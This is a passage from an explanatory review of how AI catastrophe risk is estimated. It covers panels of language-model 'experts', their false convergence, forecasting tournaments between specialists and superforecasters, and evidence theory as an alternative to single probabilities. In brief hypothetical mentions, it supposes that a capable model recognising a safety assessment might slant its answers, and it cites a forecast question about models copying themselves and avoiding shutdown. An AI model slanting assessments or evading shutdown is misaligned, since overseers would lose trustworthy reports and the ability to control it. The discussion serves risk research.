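A more serious fault appeared when the researchers gave the simulated experts the baseline ranges to start from, some of which were highly skewed. In several scenarios, the simulated experts replaced these with much narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which reduced the average risk. This effect can be large. With the lognormal distribution used in the reactor studies, lowering the 95th percentile from ten times the median to three times reduces the average by 53%, even though the median stays the same.

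Partly for this reason, the calculations implied that the best AI of late 2025 would make two of the nine kinds of attack less damaging than they would be without AI. The simulated experts had also argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. In the other seven scenarios, AI raised the expected damage, and AI that could solve every task on the tests raised it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

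### A panel made entirely of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) automated the whole panel, including the discussion. Five simulated experts give estimates with reasons, a language model facilitator summarises them without names, and the experts answer again. Fritz also worked on the cyber-risk models, so the two lines of research are not entirely separate.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested simulated experts on known quantities, the success rates of AI systems on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one rate at a time and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' rates would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

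The models' ranges were much worse than their best estimates, containing the true rate in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as calibrated intervals. Accurate best estimates are therefore no reason to trust a model's range.

The estimates did depend on relevant evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the tests, the correlation between estimates and true rates became negative on two of the three sets. With the names included, it was above 0.9 on those two. That is reassuring about how the models reached their answers, but they could see results from systems much like the ones they were estimating, whereas a catastrophe has no similar cases to interpolate from.

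Researchers also repeated the 2018 ice-sheet panel with experts simulated by two language models. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 6.5 cm of sea-level rise, compared with 12 cm from the human experts. The humans were not necessarily closer to the truth, because even 6.5 cm is more than the ice sheets would add at their recent rate of loss. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study may also have been in the models' training data, which makes any agreement with it less impressive.

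An automated panel is easy to consult again. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 observations published after 2018, its medians for the ice sheets fell by 11 to 28%. A human panel would have needed months to repeat the exercise, and its members might have stayed close to their old answers.

Reading the simulated experts' reasons also helped explain why their ransom estimates were unexpectedly low in the ransomware scenario. The worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 if they do. Most of the simulated experts had started from the product of these two numbers, $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. An expert who had only shifted or widened the low range would have hidden the misunderstanding without correcting it.

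### False convergence

Discussion between simulated experts can make them look more certain without adding information. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware test, answers from different personas on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after the facilitator's summary. Answers from the same persona on two different language models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after.

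So the personas' estimates converged within each panel, while estimates from different underlying models differed almost as much as before. An analyst who based a range on the final spread within one panel would badly understate the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between language models. Neither measure captures errors that all the models share.

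Human experts converged too. Between rounds, disagreement among the nine cybersecurity experts fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55 on Lorenz and Fritz's measure of disagreement within a panel. It fell by about three-fifths in Claude Opus 4.1's panel, from 0.49 to 0.19, and by about a fifth in GPT-5.1's, which had disagreed little to begin with, from 0.10 to 0.08. Members of any of these panels may have been copying the average rather than learning from the arguments, so larger revisions aren't necessarily better.

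Older language models also narrowed their ranges when shown a forecast that agreed with them. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave ranges for the probability of 31 events and were then shown the median forecast of a human crowd. When that median lay inside a model's range, GPT-4's range shrank from 17.8 to 14.2 percentage points on average, and Claude 2's from 11.7 to 8.3. Under the formula for combining two equally accurate forecasts, Claude 2's narrowing would be right only if its errors were uncorrelated with the crowd's.

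Both models forecast more accurately after receiving the crowd's forecasts, but a plain average of each model's first forecast and the crowd's was more accurate still.

### Experts as reviewers

Human experts have reviewed simulated experts' figures, but mainly to catch mistakes. In the cyber-risk project, one cybersecurity expert checked all the AI-related values from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for plausibility. This review was not an experiment, and it couldn't show whether the expert's changes brought the ranges closer to the truth. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this experimentally for a catastrophic risk.

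Experts also reviewed the baseline figures for attacks without AI, and the researchers usually accepted their suggestions. Murray and colleagues worry that showing experts a finished model kept their views too close to it. They suggest asking several experts to build their own models first and then reach a consensus, though this would cost more. A cheaper test would be to show the language model's range to only half of a panel. Comparing the two halves' estimates would show how much the range influences experts, though not which half was right.

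*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the validity of simulated experts among its unsolved problems. It also raises a problem of circularity, because the systems estimating the risk are the same kind as those posing it. A very capable model that recognised a safety assessment might slant its answers. Jackson and colleagues want human oversight of simulated experts and more research on how to combine human and simulated experts.

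They suggest that confidence should rise when risk models with different assumptions give similar answers. That is sound advice when the models really differ, but it gives little reason for confidence when 241 chatbots agree on 10%, or when five personas on one language model agree.

Researchers can test some parts of a risk model without waiting for a disaster. For example, they can run trials that measure how much AI helps people with a task, then compare the results with the experts' estimate for that step. Such a trial could show whether the experts' revisions made that estimate more accurate, but it would not check the other factors in the calculation or show whether the model had left out the most dangerous scenario.

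### Fifty hours of argument and very little movement

If an expert revises a language model's 10% estimate for AI catastrophe, other experts are unlikely to accept the revision, because experts barely change each other's estimates. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions) estimated the probabilities of various disasters and tried to persuade each other.

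| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 20% | 9% |

Karger recalled that AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at about 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%, so the gap may have been larger than Karger recalled. Karger acknowledges that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of such unlikely events and that both groups might be wrong.

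The gap might have arisen because the two sides hadn't understood each other. The institute tested this in a follow-up with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments well. Rodriguez and Harris quote him as seeing "very little convergence".

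He had also hoped that events in the next few years would settle the matter. The groups looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. They expected the best of these questions to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The sceptics' answers to one question illustrate why. They would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave that finding only a 1% chance. If their probabilities are consistent, their estimate without it must satisfy

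0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × estimate = 0.1%

which makes the estimate about 0.09%. The sceptics therefore thought it 99% likely that the answer would leave their view almost unchanged.

Much of the two groups' dispute was about when the danger would arrive, and their longer-term forecasts were closer than their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will exceed human performance in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

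The average of the two groups' figures for 2100 is about 12.6%, which is close to the language models' estimate but far from either group's. A reviewer who accepted the average because it matched the models' estimate would be adopting a view that neither group had defended.

Forecasters can at least record a model's range and their own revision separately, so that others can compare them later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this in 2025 when it estimated when AI would outperform the best human programmers. It published its models' results beside its forecasters' own dates, which were somewhat later because they allowed for factors the models left out. Critics objected to the models, especially the assumption that progress would keep accelerating. If the critics are right, a modest adjustment to the output was not enough. The date of a technical milestone will eventually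 be known, so it provides a better test of revision than a range for extinction does.

### Stating ignorance without a probability

Lohn thinks some of the disagreement comes from asking for a probability at all, because a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides could have a star. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

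Lohn uses evidence theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, to keep these answers apart. An expert divides 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. Then

belief = C

plausibility = 100% − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Belief measures the evidence for a catastrophe, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. The table shows how the same probability can reflect different states of knowledge. The numbers are Lohn's illustrations, since nobody asked the groups in the follow-up study to divide their views this way.

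| Possible view | Belief | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, well informed | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Concerned, mostly ignorant | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Concerned, same belief as the sceptic below | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The last two rows have equal evidence for a catastrophe, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. People with those views would make more progress by discussing the evidence *against* a catastrophe.

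The split also indicates how easily new evidence could move a probability. In the second row, raising belief from 0.1 to 0.2% and lowering ignorance by the same amount would raise the probability from 25 to 40%. The same amount of evidence would hardly change the probability in the first row. An ordinary probability interval can express some of this, but it doesn't separate evidence against a disaster from a lack of evidence.

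The method is much less convincing for combining experts' views. Suppose one expert assigns a belief of 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both leave the rest unassigned out of ignorance, the combined belief is 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2%, while a rival rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming.

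These rules also assume independent evidence, so they would give far too much weight to agreement among language models. Suppose 241 models are each 10% certain of a catastrophe and otherwise ignorant. The combined belief in a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9²⁴¹, about one part in 100 billion short of certainty. If each model instead assigned the other 90% to no catastrophe, the combined belief would be practically zero. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which would leave 241 identical answers at 10%.

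The range can also be hard to act on. If a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, a government can't decide whether to pay for it from a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Someone has to choose a number between the two, and that choice may affect the decision more than all the evidence behind them.

Lohn argues that his method describes and communicates uncertainty better, not that it is more accurate. He would still have policymakers ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. Experts reviewing a language model's estimate could ask the model the same two questions. If its evidence is mainly other people's survey answers, the experts should go back to the surveys, where the disagreement is still visible.
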